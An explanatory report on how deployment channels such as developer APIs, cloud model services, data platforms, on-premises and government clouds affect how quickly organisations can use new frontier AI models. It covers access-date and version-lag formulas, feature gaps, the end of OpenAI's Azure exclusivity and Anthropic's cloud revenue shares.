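# How deployment channels shape the speed at which frontier AI reaches organisations

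## What deployment channels are, and the steps between a model's release and its use

A deployment channel is the technical and contractual route by which an organisation uses an AI model. Channels include the developer's own website, cloud providers, data platforms, machines in the customer's own data centre and government networks. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, because developers replace these models every few months and let outsiders send requests to most of them but not download them. What an organisation can do with AI therefore depends partly on which channels offer the newest model, how long after release they offer it, and which of its functions they leave out.

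OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July 2026. The three organisations in this example are imaginary, but the dates on which their channels opened are real. A software firm with an account at Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, could use GPT-5.6 the same day, when Microsoft (2026) offered all three versions, Sol (the most capable), Terra (a cheaper middle version) and Luna (the cheapest). A bank that buys its computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to wait for Sol until 13 July, the launch date in AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, and then for its own security department. A US federal department that builds its software in Microsoft's separate cloud for public bodies got the three models on 9 September, the date of Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). By then, OpenAI had already announced a successor,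 GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to the data company Snowflake.

Some government users got access much sooner than those two months suggest. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its chat product for organisations, one day after the public release, and that staff at the US health department had it by late July. The same ministry could therefore have been one day or two months behind the software firm, depending on the channel and on what it wanted to do. A few organisations had access even before 9 July. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI gave a preview in late June to around 20 organisations that the US government had approved. The day of general availability is still the more useful starting point for measuring delay, because the preview excluded nearly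 every organisation.

### The kinds of channel

The simplest channel is the developer's own service. The organisation signs a contract with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and uses the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software call the model. The channel delay is zero by definition, and new functions tend to appear here first. However, the organisation has to vet a new supplier, agree a new contract and send data outside the systems it already controls.

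A managed model service is one through which a cloud provider sells access to models from several developers. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry are the main examples in this report, and Google Cloud has its own. Customers use their existing cloud account, logins and billing. The company that sends the bill is not always the inference operator, the company that runs the model and processes the customer's data. When a firm uses Anthropic's Claude models through Foundry, Microsoft sends the bill, but Anthropic runs the models and is the data processor. On Bedrock, AWS runs them, according to Anthropic's *Features overview*.

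In a governed-data environment, the platform's owner brings the model to the organisation's data, which already sits on the platform under access rules, logging and audit. Snowflake and Databricks run platforms of this kind. Snowflake (2026) offered GPT-5.6 inside its security perimeter on release day, though only as a private preview. Platform-wide release dates can make a channel look slightly faster than it is. Databricks (2026) stages its releases and warns that an account may not get an update until a week or more after the official date.

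An on-premises model runs on hardware in the organisation's own data centre or a dedicated one. One option is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with closed models, which outsiders reach only through an API. Claude is a closed model, but on 2 December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run it inside their own data centres for the first time. The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Amazon is aiming the service at public bodies and regulated firms that must keep certain data on site, and at companies that own data-centre space but lack the equipment and skills to fill it with AI hardware. An on-premises system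 need not be air-gapped (physically cut off from the public internet), but if it is, someone has to carry each new model in by hand.

A sovereign cloud keeps data, staff or legal control within one jurisdiction. AWS runs one for Europe, where services may differ from those elsewhere, according to its documentation. Several weaker arrangements with similar names restrict where data is processed but don't change who owns the provider. Microsoft's Asia-Pacific data zone, which opened on the day GPT-5.6 was released, keeps processing inside the region. Amazon offers GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna with processing inside India, and lists financial services first among the intended customers. These options may be enough for a bank whose regulator asks only where the data goes.

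Providers build government and classified networks as clouds separate from their commercial ones. Before an agency can put its data into such a system, a government body must formally approve it by granting an authorisation to operate. US civilian agencies rely heavily on FedRAMP, a shared programme that certifies cloud services at set levels of sensitivity. ChatGPT Enterprise is certified at the Moderate level, which is enough for controlled but unclassified information. Classified work runs on its own separate networks. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 arrived in the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds on 15 January 2026.

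The record only partly supports these networks' reputation for receiving models late. AWS made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 available in GovCloud, its US government cloud, on 1 September 2026 (AWS, *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available*, 2026), and its notice to commercial customers has the same date (AWS, 2026). Delays vary by model, over time and between channels of the same type.

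### From release to use

Putting a newly released model to use in an organisation takes five pieces of work. Much of this work, but not all, can start before the model arrives.

| Step | Who does it | What can start early | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting the model to the channel | Developer and channel operator | Nearly everything, if the developer shares the model before release | The public launch |
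| Security and legal approval | The customer, and in government an authorising body | Review of the channel, the supplier and the data flows | Tests of the new model, and a check of any terms peculiar to it |
| Purchasing | Customer and seller | Budget and framework contract | In some public programmes, everything until certification |
| Connection to data and software | The customer's engineers | Cleaning data, documenting processes, building on an older model | Final tests with the new model |
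| Training of staff | The customer | Practice on an older model | Practice with functions that are new |

Porting means getting the model to run on the operator's chips and behind the operator's interface. Platforms sometimes differ as a result. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, requests for Claude Fable 5.2 to operate a computer through an older version of the tool return an error on every platform except Bedrock, where the old version still works. But porting need not delay customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the model was available through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, so the partners must have done their share of the work beforehand.

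Approval can take far longer. For *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) interviewed managers about 51 AI deployments that had produced measurable value. One was at a large US retail bank whose policy prohibited any software or hardware outside the corporate firewall, which ruled out cloud AI. The bank changed the policy and built a system around the model. The system replaces names, account numbers and sums of money in a customer's message with invented ones, sends the result to the cloud to find out what the customer wants, and restores the real values when the answer returns. Projects in this kind of environment took several years to set up. However, the bank had to do most of that work only once, and later projects reuse the same pipelines and contracts.

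Pereira and colleagues also report that security requirements stopped none of the projects in the 12 cases with complete data. That finding deserves little weight, because a sample of successful deployments could hardly include a project that had been stopped. The point about reuse is more reliable, and suggests that approval takes a long time for the first model an organisation takes from a channel but much less for the next, as long as the terms stay the same.

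A new model can come with different data retention terms from earlier ones. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2, and a customer that insists on zero retention cannot use the model without Anthropic's express authorisation. A lawyer who approved an earlier Claude model on the understanding that nobody would store the prompts has to review the new terms.

The big clouds have an obvious advantage in purchasing. Customers can buy Claude through an existing Azure agreement, which according to Anthropic removes the need for separate vendor approvals, and the spending counts towards sums they have already committed to Microsoft. OpenAI also began selling ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS's marketplace in November (OpenAI, 2026). These are sellers' descriptions, and buyers may still want to make their own checks. If Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, a bank's risk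 office may well want to examine Anthropic, even if the bank buys through a cloud provider. Federal purchasing is stricter, because a supplier must have FedRAMP certification before it can join OneGov, the programme through which US agencies buy technology at temporary discounts.

Customers mostly handle connection and training themselves. One logistics company in the Stanford interviews received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year and wanted AI to read them. It first had to reduce about 750 overlapping invoice templates, which required no AI model. Its specialists then checked thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal jobs. Pereira and colleagues' interviewees named change management, data quality or process redesign as the hardest part of their projects in 77% of cases. Customers also have to repeat some of the connection work with each new model. Anthropic warns that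 code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can break on Claude Haiku 5.5.

Because the steps overlap, the total wait is the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, which is usually much less than their sum. Suppose a channel needs two months to port a model. The security review takes three months, two of which can be done without the model. Cleaning the data takes four months and doesn't require the model either. Final connection and testing take one month after everything else is done. Done one after the other, these steps take ten months. If the organisation starts on release day and overlaps what it can, it finishes cleaning the data in month four and testing in month five. Removing the porting delay would not shorten the five months, because cleaning the data takes longer than porting the model and completing the security review.

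For an organisation that has already cleaned its data and vetted the channel for an earlier model, the same two-month porting delay raises the total from two months to four. These figures are invented, but in general channel delay matters most when the customer is otherwise ready.

Providers can also help customers use the waiting time. Microsoft plans the replacement of old models in Azure Government in two steps, which make use of the new model being available earlier in its commercial cloud. An agency can test the new model there first, at least with non-sensitive data.

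### Availability, permission, adoption and depth of use

Announcements about AI in organisations often run together four facts that need separate evidence.

A model is available to an organisation when a channel open to that organisation offers it. A person also needs permission, which means that the organisation's rules and the model's own terms allow that person to use it for a given purpose. For example, Snowflake has a command that lists the AI models in a customer's account. According to Snowflake's *SHOW CORTEX BASE MODELS command (General availability)* (2026), the command filters the list by the permissions attached to the user's role, so two colleagues with different roles can get different lists.

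Adoption means that people in the organisation use AI. A diffusion curve, which plots the share of potential users who have adopted a technology against time, normally tracks only this. Depth of use is how much they use AI after adopting it, from asking an occasional question to having a system carry out whole processes. When the US health department opened GPT-5.6 to all its staff, it made the model available and, for most purposes, permitted its use, but that didn't determine how many staff would use it or for what. Depth can stay low even among enthusiasts. Agents, which are systems that carry out several steps on their own, made up only 20% of the successful deployments that Pereira and colleagues examined.

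Each of the four usually leads to the next, but people often adopt tools without permission. A semiconductor manufacturer in the Stanford interviews checked what its staff were using and found 1,500 or 1,600 different AI tools. Doctors elsewhere took up transcription software without approval because their hospitals were too slow to evaluate it. Pereira and colleagues cite industry surveys in which 70% to 80% of employees who use AI at work rely on tools their employer has not approved. Dating adoption from official approval therefore places some of it too late. But this early adoption probably tends to be shallow, because an unapproved chatbot on a doctor's private phone, for example, has no connection to the hospital's records.

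### Access date and version lag

An organisation's access date is the first date on which it may use a given model through some channel open to it. Let R be the model's release date, D(c) the delay before the model reaches channel c, and P(c) the organisation's own approval time for that channel. Then

access date = the smallest value of R + D(c) + P(c), over all channels c open to the organisation.

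P(c) includes only the approval work that remains after the model reaches the channel. If the security department does half its review in advance, only the other half goes into the sum.

For the bank on AWS, R is 9 July and D is 4 days. If its own approval takes 90 days, the access date is 11 October, and the channel accounts for about 4% of the wait. The ministry has two channels. Through Azure Government, D is 62 days, and with an assumed 30 days for the ministry's own approval, the access date is 9 October. Through ChatGPT Enterprise, D is 1 day, and with an assumed 14 days for approval, the date is 24 July. The formula uses the earlier date, so a slow channel doesn't delay an organisation that can use a fast one for the same purpose. But a chat product may be fine for drafting letters and useless for a benefits system that the ministry has built inside Azure Government, and that system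 would have to wait for the slow channel.

Access dates describe the arrival of one model. Over several years the more telling quantity is how old the model in use is on an ordinary day. Suppose that each refresh of the channel installs a model released d months earlier, and that refreshes come every r months. Just after a refresh the model is d months old. It ages by one month per month until the next refresh, when it is d + r months old. The age rises in a straight line between those two values, so

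average age = d + r/2, and maximum age = d + r.

With d = 2 and r = 6, the model in use is on average 2 + 3 = 5 months old and at most 8. A channel that gets each model on release day and refreshes every two months has d = 0 and r = 2, so its model is on average 1 month old and at most 2. A channel's version lag is the average age of its model minus the average age of the fastest channel's model, here 5 − 1 = 4 months.

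The figures are plausible. Azure Government got GPT-5.6 two months after release, which matches d = 2. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after it released GPT-5.6, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so both intervals are close to r = 2. The six-month refresh is an assumption, representing an organisation that changes its models twice a year.

In the example, two of the four months of lag come from the late arrival of each model and two from less frequent refreshes. If an agency persuaded its provider to deliver on release day but still refreshed twice a year, its models would be three months old on average, two months behind the fastest channel. Complaints about lag tend to focus on the delivery delay (d), although customers often control the refresh schedule (r) themselves.

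Matters can be worse than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, the formula treats each refresh as a complete replacement, but catalogues keep old models next to new ones, and some users will stay with what they know. Microsoft's list of models for Azure Government, for example, has carried GPT-5.1, marked as new, beside the older GPT-4.1 series. Second, Microsoft sets a model's retirement date in Azure Government to match the commercial one. A model that arrives two months late therefore has two months less of useful life there, and the agency must spread the cost of testing and connecting it over a shorter period.

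A model's age in months is also only a proxy for the capability an organisation loses by using it instead of a newer one. An eight-month-old model may be nearly as good as its successor at summarising letters but much worse at writing software.

### The feature gap

A channel can deliver the right model on time but without some of the functions the customer expects. The feature gap is the set of functions that a model has in one channel but lacks in another.

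The gaps between channels are unusually well documented for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with AI. According to Anthropic's *Availability by model provider*, a programmer who uses it through Amazon Bedrock has no built-in web search, fast mode or central dashboard for usage. Bedrock users also lack everything that requires a personal or company subscription to Claude, including sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud and automatic code review. Some of these gaps have workarounds. For example, the tool can still read a web page if it has the exact address. The core of the product, including helper agents and plug-ins, works in every channel. Channels run by the developer can also lack features that are available elsewhere. The link to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, works through Bedrock but not through the separate AWS offering in which customers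 call Anthropic's own API.

Feature gaps can close with time. Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry in June 2026, but web search, web fetching and three other functions reached the Azure-hosted version only on 17 August, as Virtualization Review's *As with VS Code, Microsoft Foundry Meets Claude on Its Own Terms* (2026) reported. A team that wanted Claude to summarise documents had access in June, but a team that wanted a research assistant to look things up on the web through the Azure-hosted version effectively had to wait until August. D(c) should therefore run until the last function that the task needs has arrived, so one model in one channel can have several access dates.

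Customers can sometimes get more functions, or get a model sooner, if they accept a different hosting location. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes two versions of the Foundry offering. One runs in Azure, with Azure's controls and a US data zone. The other runs on Anthropic's side, and Anthropic recommends it to customers who need the full set of functions or a model that Azure does not have yet. An organisation that must keep its data in Azure, often for the same reasons it chose Foundry, has to wait for the missing functions and models to arrive there.

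Sometimes a channel receives a new release without its best model. On 24 August 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 for GovCloud but did not mention Sol. AWS describes Terra as performing at the level of GPT-5.5 for half the cost. By that description, an agency using Terra gets the previous generation's performance at a lower price. That may be a good bargain for routine work, but it does not help an agency that was waiting for Sol to take on a task GPT-5.5 could not do. A spreadsheet of channels and dates would still list GPT-5.6 as available to both agencies 46 days after release.

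## Selling one model through several clouds

Most large companies already rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, each of which runs a managed model service. A company that gets a frontier model through its existing cloud instead of from the developer shortens its approval time, P(c), but sometimes accepts a longer wait for the model to arrive, D(c). It gets the model sooner if it saves more approval time than the extra wait adds.

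### What an existing account saves

Before staff can send company data to OpenAI, the purchasing department has to review OpenAI's finances, the security department has to examine its controls, and lawyers have to settle liability. A company that has already vetted AWS can avoid a new supplier review by getting the same model through Amazon Bedrock, though it still has to check the model and any terms specific to it.

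The customer also needs technical controls that set who may call the model, over which network, and where the records of each call go. According to Amazon (2026), OpenAI's models on Bedrock use the customer's existing access rules for users and programs, private network connections, encryption and activity logs. Claude on Microsoft Foundry likewise works with Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, and with the permissions a customer has already assigned to each role. For a new supplier, the customer's engineers would have to build equivalent controls and get them through a security review.

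The bill also joins one that the finance department already pays. On Azure, all Claude usage appears as a single line.

Committed cloud spending matters more. A large customer often promises a cloud provider a minimum amount of spending over one or more years in return for a discount, and generally owes the difference if it falls short. Spending on OpenAI's models through Bedrock counts towards such a promise to AWS, and spending on Claude through Foundry counts towards one to Microsoft. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) sets prices equal to OpenAI's own, and AWS did the same for GPT-5.6. Suppose a firm has promised AWS $20 million this year but is heading for $18 million. If it buys $2 million of GPT-5.6 directly from OpenAI, it pays $22 million in total, because it still owes AWS the shortfall. If it buys the same amount through Bedrock,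 it pays $20 million. Up to the shortfall, the model costs the firm nothing extra. A firm that will exceed its commitment anyway pays about the same either way, but its managers can still start now from an existing budget instead of waiting for next year's.

*现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, puts the AWS backlog, meaning contracted spending that customers have yet to use, at $578 billion. Much of that does not come from ordinary companies' budgets, since it presumably includes the $100 billion or more that OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised AWS for their own computing.

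Developers have begun to do the same. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has been moving business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, in which they commit to a minimum spend in return for cheaper usage. If such a contract covers only direct purchases, it encourages the customer to buy from the developer rather than through a cloud.

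It is hard to say how many days companies save by buying a model through a cloud provider. Microsoft says that most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data rather than model quality. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells services meant to solve those problems and gives no figures. A good test would compare how long one company takes to approve the same model when buying it through a cloud provider and when buying it directly from the developer.

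### Who runs the model

A customer can find both OpenAI's models and Claude in the Foundry catalogue, log in to them with the same account and pay for them on the same invoice. But Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models itself, whereas Anthropic runs it for Claude, even on Azure's machines, and is responsible for the service's reliability.

European buyers noticed this as soon as Claude became generally available on Foundry. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* collected their reactions. One AI engineer wrote that the arrangement would "ruffle some feathers" in German companies and that OpenAI's models on Azure were much easier to get approved. A consultant said a big Dutch bank did not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry at all. An IT architect in cancer care said their organisation used OpenAI on Azure because it needed a guarantee that data would be processed inside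 the EU.

Their objections come down to three facts about the service at launch:

- Customers could choose between global processing and a US data zone. There was no European zone. A customer could deploy Claude at an address in Sweden, but under the "Global Standard" type the actual processing could happen anywhere.
- Anthropic was an independent processor of prompts and answers, so a European company had a second firm to assess under data protection law.
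- Automatic safeguards could flag a conversation for review by Anthropic's staff, in which case the data could leave Azure.

OpenAI's models on Azure had a European zone, and the data stayed within Microsoft's control. Microsoft offers zero retention for Claude, but that only determines how long Anthropic keeps the text, not where it processes it. InfoQ also mentions that Anthropic is subject to US law, but that can't explain the preference, since Microsoft is an American company too.

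The reactions come from LinkedIn and Reddit, and the account of the Dutch bank's refusal is second-hand, so they are weak evidence of how many European companies turned Claude down. The missing European zone is much better documented. Anthropic's own compliance page listed Foundry in Europe as "Coming 2026", with no exact date.

For a bank that must keep its data processing in the EU, a channel without a European zone has no access date until one opens, so the access-date formula leaves it out. The bank might still get Claude through Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, where the model runs in the customer's own cloud environment, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by InfoQ. But if the bank has only an Azure account, it has to vet a new cloud provider and loses most of the savings that made the cloud channel attractive.

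Regions can open at different times even when the cloud provider runs the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available on Bedrock on 1 June 2026, but AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models now available* (2026) dates their arrival in the Northern Virginia region to 11 June. That ten-day gap can matter to a team whose rules keep its application and data in Virginia, though it hardly matters in a forecast that covers years.

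Customers may also have to wait for capacity, even when a model is listed in a cloud's catalogue. After Claude became generally available on Foundry, two practitioners quoted by InfoQ complained online that they still had to request capacity through a form and hope for approval. For such a customer, D(c) should run until the provider grants the capacity. Some models also require separate enrolment. In August 2026, Amazon added two OpenAI cybersecurity models to Bedrock only for eligible customers, who apply through OpenAI or their AWS account team.

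Functions can also arrive late, as with web search for Claude on Azure. In OpenAI's launch on Bedrock, the delay affected Bedrock Managed Agents, a product that AWS and OpenAI had built together. It gives each AI agent its own identity and keeps its memory from one step to the next. Managed Agents entered limited preview in April along with the models and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The June notice of general availability covered the models and Codex but not Managed Agents. A company that wanted a chatbot could therefore go into production in June, while one that had planned around the agent service still had only a preview.

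### The end of OpenAI's exclusivity on Azure

Until 27 April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud provider allowed to resell OpenAI's models. A company on AWS that wanted them could open an Azure account, sign a contract directly with OpenAI, or settle for another developer's model on Bedrock. Many went to Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere* reports that one of them, Superhuman (formerly Grammarly), turned to Microsoft for AI services because no other cloud had OpenAI's models.

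The two companies then changed their contract. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. It also keeps a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, now subject to a cap. OpenAI must still release its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot or will not support what they need.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI on Amazon Bedrock | Delay |
|---|---|---|
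| 28 April | Limited preview, starting with GPT-5.4 | 1 day after exclusivity ended |
| 1 June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex generally available | 35 days after exclusivity ended |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 generally available | Same day as OpenAI's release |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra generally available | 5 days after OpenAI's announcement |

The dates from July on show that the Azure-first clause has delayed AWS customers very little so far. Amazon's log lists GPT-5.6 on Bedrock on release day, four days before the launch date in AWS's documentation for Sol. If the log is right, the AWS bank in the earlier example had no channel delay.

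Porting a frontier model to a new cloud takes more than a day, but OpenAI and Amazon had announced their partnership in February and had at least two months to prepare. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* summarises press reports that Microsoft executives were worried in March that the planned AWS product would break the exclusivity agreement, and that they had considered legal action. The contract was therefore the main obstacle to a preview for AWS customers in the last weeks before 27 April. The remaining work took 35 days, compared with about three years of exclusivity.

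This comes close to a natural experiment. One term of a contract changed on a known day, while OpenAI's models and prices stayed the same. If channels matter a great deal, use of OpenAI's models should then have risen much more among AWS customers than among Azure customers.

OpenAI expected a jump. In an April memo, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had "also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many meant Bedrock. She called the demand through Amazon "frankly staggering", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). But the reported passages put no figure on lost sales, and Dresser wrote about two weeks before customers could get even a preview on Bedrock. The demand must have been mostly enquiries, and she is likely to have described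 them generously in a memo meant to rally staff behind a new partner. OpenAI's willingness to pay for the change may be better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* reports that OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's models as part of the revised deal.

Few figures show what customers did afterwards. On the October earnings call, Amazon said that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, and that the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) had grown nearly 17-fold. Amazon (2026) reports that total AWS sales rose 39.3% in the third quarter. None of these figures separates OpenAI's models from Claude and other models.

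There are two further reasons not to credit OpenAI's arrival with the growth. The third quarter was the sixth in a row in which AWS's growth accelerated, so the acceleration began about a year before the first OpenAI preview. And Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers took new AI capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. When a provider sells everything it can install, its total sales depend mostly on how fast it installs chips, and a popular new model changes who uses the chips more than how much the provider sells.

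A clear jump in OpenAI's sales on AWS would not show how much the exclusivity had slowed the use of AI, because AWS customers already had Claude on Bedrock. Some customers who adopted GPT-5.5 in June will have used it in place of Claude, and others will have used both. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports Jassy's prediction that within two to three years six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads. Jassy has a commercial interest in this view, since Amazon sells a multi-model service. But the more alike the models are, the less an organisation loses when its cloud lacks one of them, so exclusivity probably hurt OpenAI much more than it hurt the economy.

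### Claude's path to a third cloud

Anthropic already sold Claude through Amazon and Google when it announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025. Claude, hosted on Azure, became generally available on Microsoft Foundry about seven months later, at the end of June 2026. The first models there were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sonnet 5 followed within days.

Some Azure customers could start sooner. Before June, Foundry offered a preview of Claude that ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic still offers that hosting as a second option. Companies that only wanted Microsoft's billing and logins could use the preview if their rules allowed previews. Those that needed processing inside Azure had to wait until June or vet Anthropic directly, which was faster if the review took less than seven months.

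In both cases, opening the channel was the slow part. OpenAI took about three months to go from announcing the Amazon partnership to general availability on Bedrock, and its later models then arrived within days. Claude took seven months on Azure. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Microsoft's customers could get it the same day, though perhaps only in the version that Anthropic hosts. A forecast should therefore include a delay of several months once for each new pairing of developer and cloud, and only a few days for each model after that.

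### What Anthropic's revenue can tell

The best figures on sales through clouds come from Anthropic's preparations to go public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Reuters had seen a confidential draft a month earlier. According to its account, relayed by 龙 (2026) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, sales through Amazon and Google rose from 11% of revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Multiplying these shares by the total revenues in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives approximate dollar amounts.

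| Period | Total revenue | Share through clouds | Through clouds | All other sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | 11% | $5m | $36m |
| 2024 | $386m | 32% | $124m | $262m |
| 2025 | $4,585m | 47% | $2,160m | $2,430m |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286m | 48% | $7,820m | $8,470m |

The cloud share of sales alone can't show whether clouds brought Claude to companies that would otherwise have gone without it. Suppose a developer has sales of 100, of which 32 go through clouds and 68 are direct. The cloud share would rise to 47% if existing customers moved 15 of their spending from direct contracts to clouds, which would change only how they paid and leave total sales at 100. It would also rise to 47% if nobody moved and new customers spent 28 through clouds, which would raise total sales to 128.

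Anthropic's cloud sales in 2025 were more than five times its entire revenue in 2024, so most of that money cannot be existing spending that moved to the clouds. Direct sales did not shrink either. They grew about ninefold in 2025, while cloud sales grew about 17-fold. But some of the new cloud spending might have happened without the clouds. For example, a company could have spent $1 million directly in 2024, moved to Bedrock, and spent $15 million there in 2025 because its programmers had come to rely on Claude. All $15 million would count as cloud revenue, though the company might have spent just as much under its old contract.

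Growth in the share also slowed at about the time Claude reached its third cloud, from 15 percentage points in 2025 to one in the first half of 2026. This is a weak test of Foundry's effect because general availability came at the very end of that half-year. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, gives the 48% figure for January to September, which would include Foundry's first full quarter. If that is right, a third cloud made almost no difference to the share even then.

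Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of organisations using Claude. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each. If one of them bought through a cloud, it made up a quarter of all cloud sales. The cloud providers are themselves customers of Anthropic, as 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026) notes. A few large buyers could change the clouds' share of revenue by many percentage points without any more organisations starting to use Claude.

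Anthropic's accounting slightly inflates the cloud share. The company counts the full price of a cloud sale as revenue, on the grounds that it sets the price and delivers the service, and books the cloud provider's cut as a marketing cost. According to Reuters, OpenAI told investors that this method overstated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting rules. In 2025 the cut was about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. Subtracting it from both cloud sales and the total lowers the 2025 cloud share from 47% to 43%.

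Could the fee itself be evidence that the clouds bring new business? Let f be the fraction of cloud sales that Anthropic would not have made otherwise, and m its margin on each dollar of sales before the fee. The new sales earn f × m per dollar sold through clouds, and Anthropic pays the 16 cents on every such dollar, old or new. The channel therefore pays for itself if

f × m > 0.16.

According to Kahn, serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 against revenue of $16.3 billion, so its margin m was about 0.85. At that margin, selling through clouds pays for itself if at least 19% of cloud sales are new. A year earlier, the cost was about $1 billion and revenue was $1.16 billion, which makes m about 0.12. Because that was less than the 2025 fee, cloud sales would have lost money even if all of them had been new. Anthropic still sold through clouds, perhaps to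 grow faster or to maintain its relations with Amazon and Google, which are also its investors and suppliers. Its willingness to pay the fee is therefore weak evidence that the clouds brought in new customers.

Anthropic must already hold records that could largely show whether cloud sales bring in new customers or move existing ones from direct contracts. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay the company $1 million or more a year. For each of them, the useful records are the dates of the first purchase through any channel and the first through a cloud, and spending before and after that first cloud purchase. Customers who first bought through a cloud may be new business. Those who had a direct contract first are switchers, and their spending after the switch can be compared with that of similar customers who kept buying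 directly.

Even a first purchase through a cloud doesn't prove that the customer would otherwise have stayed away. The opening of a new channel gives better leverage, because it reaches some firms and not others. For OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock, let A be the percentage of firms based on AWS that use OpenAI's models, and B the same percentage for firms based on Azure. Then

effect of the channel = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

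As a hypothetical example, suppose that in the year after OpenAI's models become available on AWS, the share of firms using them rises from 20% to 32% among AWS customers and from 40% to 46% among Azure customers. The estimated effect is 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points. If the share using any frontier model rises from 60% to 68% among AWS customers and from 62% to 69% among Azure customers, the effect on overall use is only 1 point, and most of OpenAI's gain came from other developers. Real firms would complicate the comparison because some use both clouds and some chose Azure because they were already keen on AI. Invoices alone would mislead, because a firm that moves its Claude usage to Bedrock disappears from the list of companies paying Anthropic.

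### What developers and customers give up

The fee is the visible cost to a developer. OpenAI must also pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, even on sales through AWS.

Dependence on the cloud providers may turn out to be the larger drawback. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. It warns in its prospectus that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they promote its products. They also collect payments from its customers. At the end of 2025, third parties were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute over computing could therefore also disrupt Anthropic's sales and the collection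 of its payments.

So far this is only a warning in a document meant to list risks, and press accounts of the prospectus describe no case in which a cloud provider held Claude back. If one did, customers would probably first notice something mundane, such as a new model reaching that cloud weeks after the others or a capacity request going unanswered.

Buying a model through a cloud adds little to the price, at least where the cloud matches the developer's, but customers get fewer features and are less free to switch clouds. Anthropic says it aims to bring the Azure-hosted version of Claude level with its own "over time", which gives customers no date to plan around. A multi-model service makes it easier to change models but can make it harder to change clouds. A company that builds its agents on Bedrock Managed Agents, with their identities, logs and memory all inside AWS, would have to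 rebuild much of that to run the same OpenAI model on Azure.

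## Bringing the model to data that is already under control

A frontier model that a bank buys through its cloud account has a great deal of general information about banking but none about the bank's clients. It can explain what a loan covenant is (a borrower's promise, such as keeping its debt below four times its profit). To determine whether a particular client has broken one, it needs to read the loan agreement and the client's latest accounts. Similarly, a hospital's chatbot can list the drugs that interact with a blood thinner, but a doctor usually wants to know about one patient, and the answer depends on that patient's chart.

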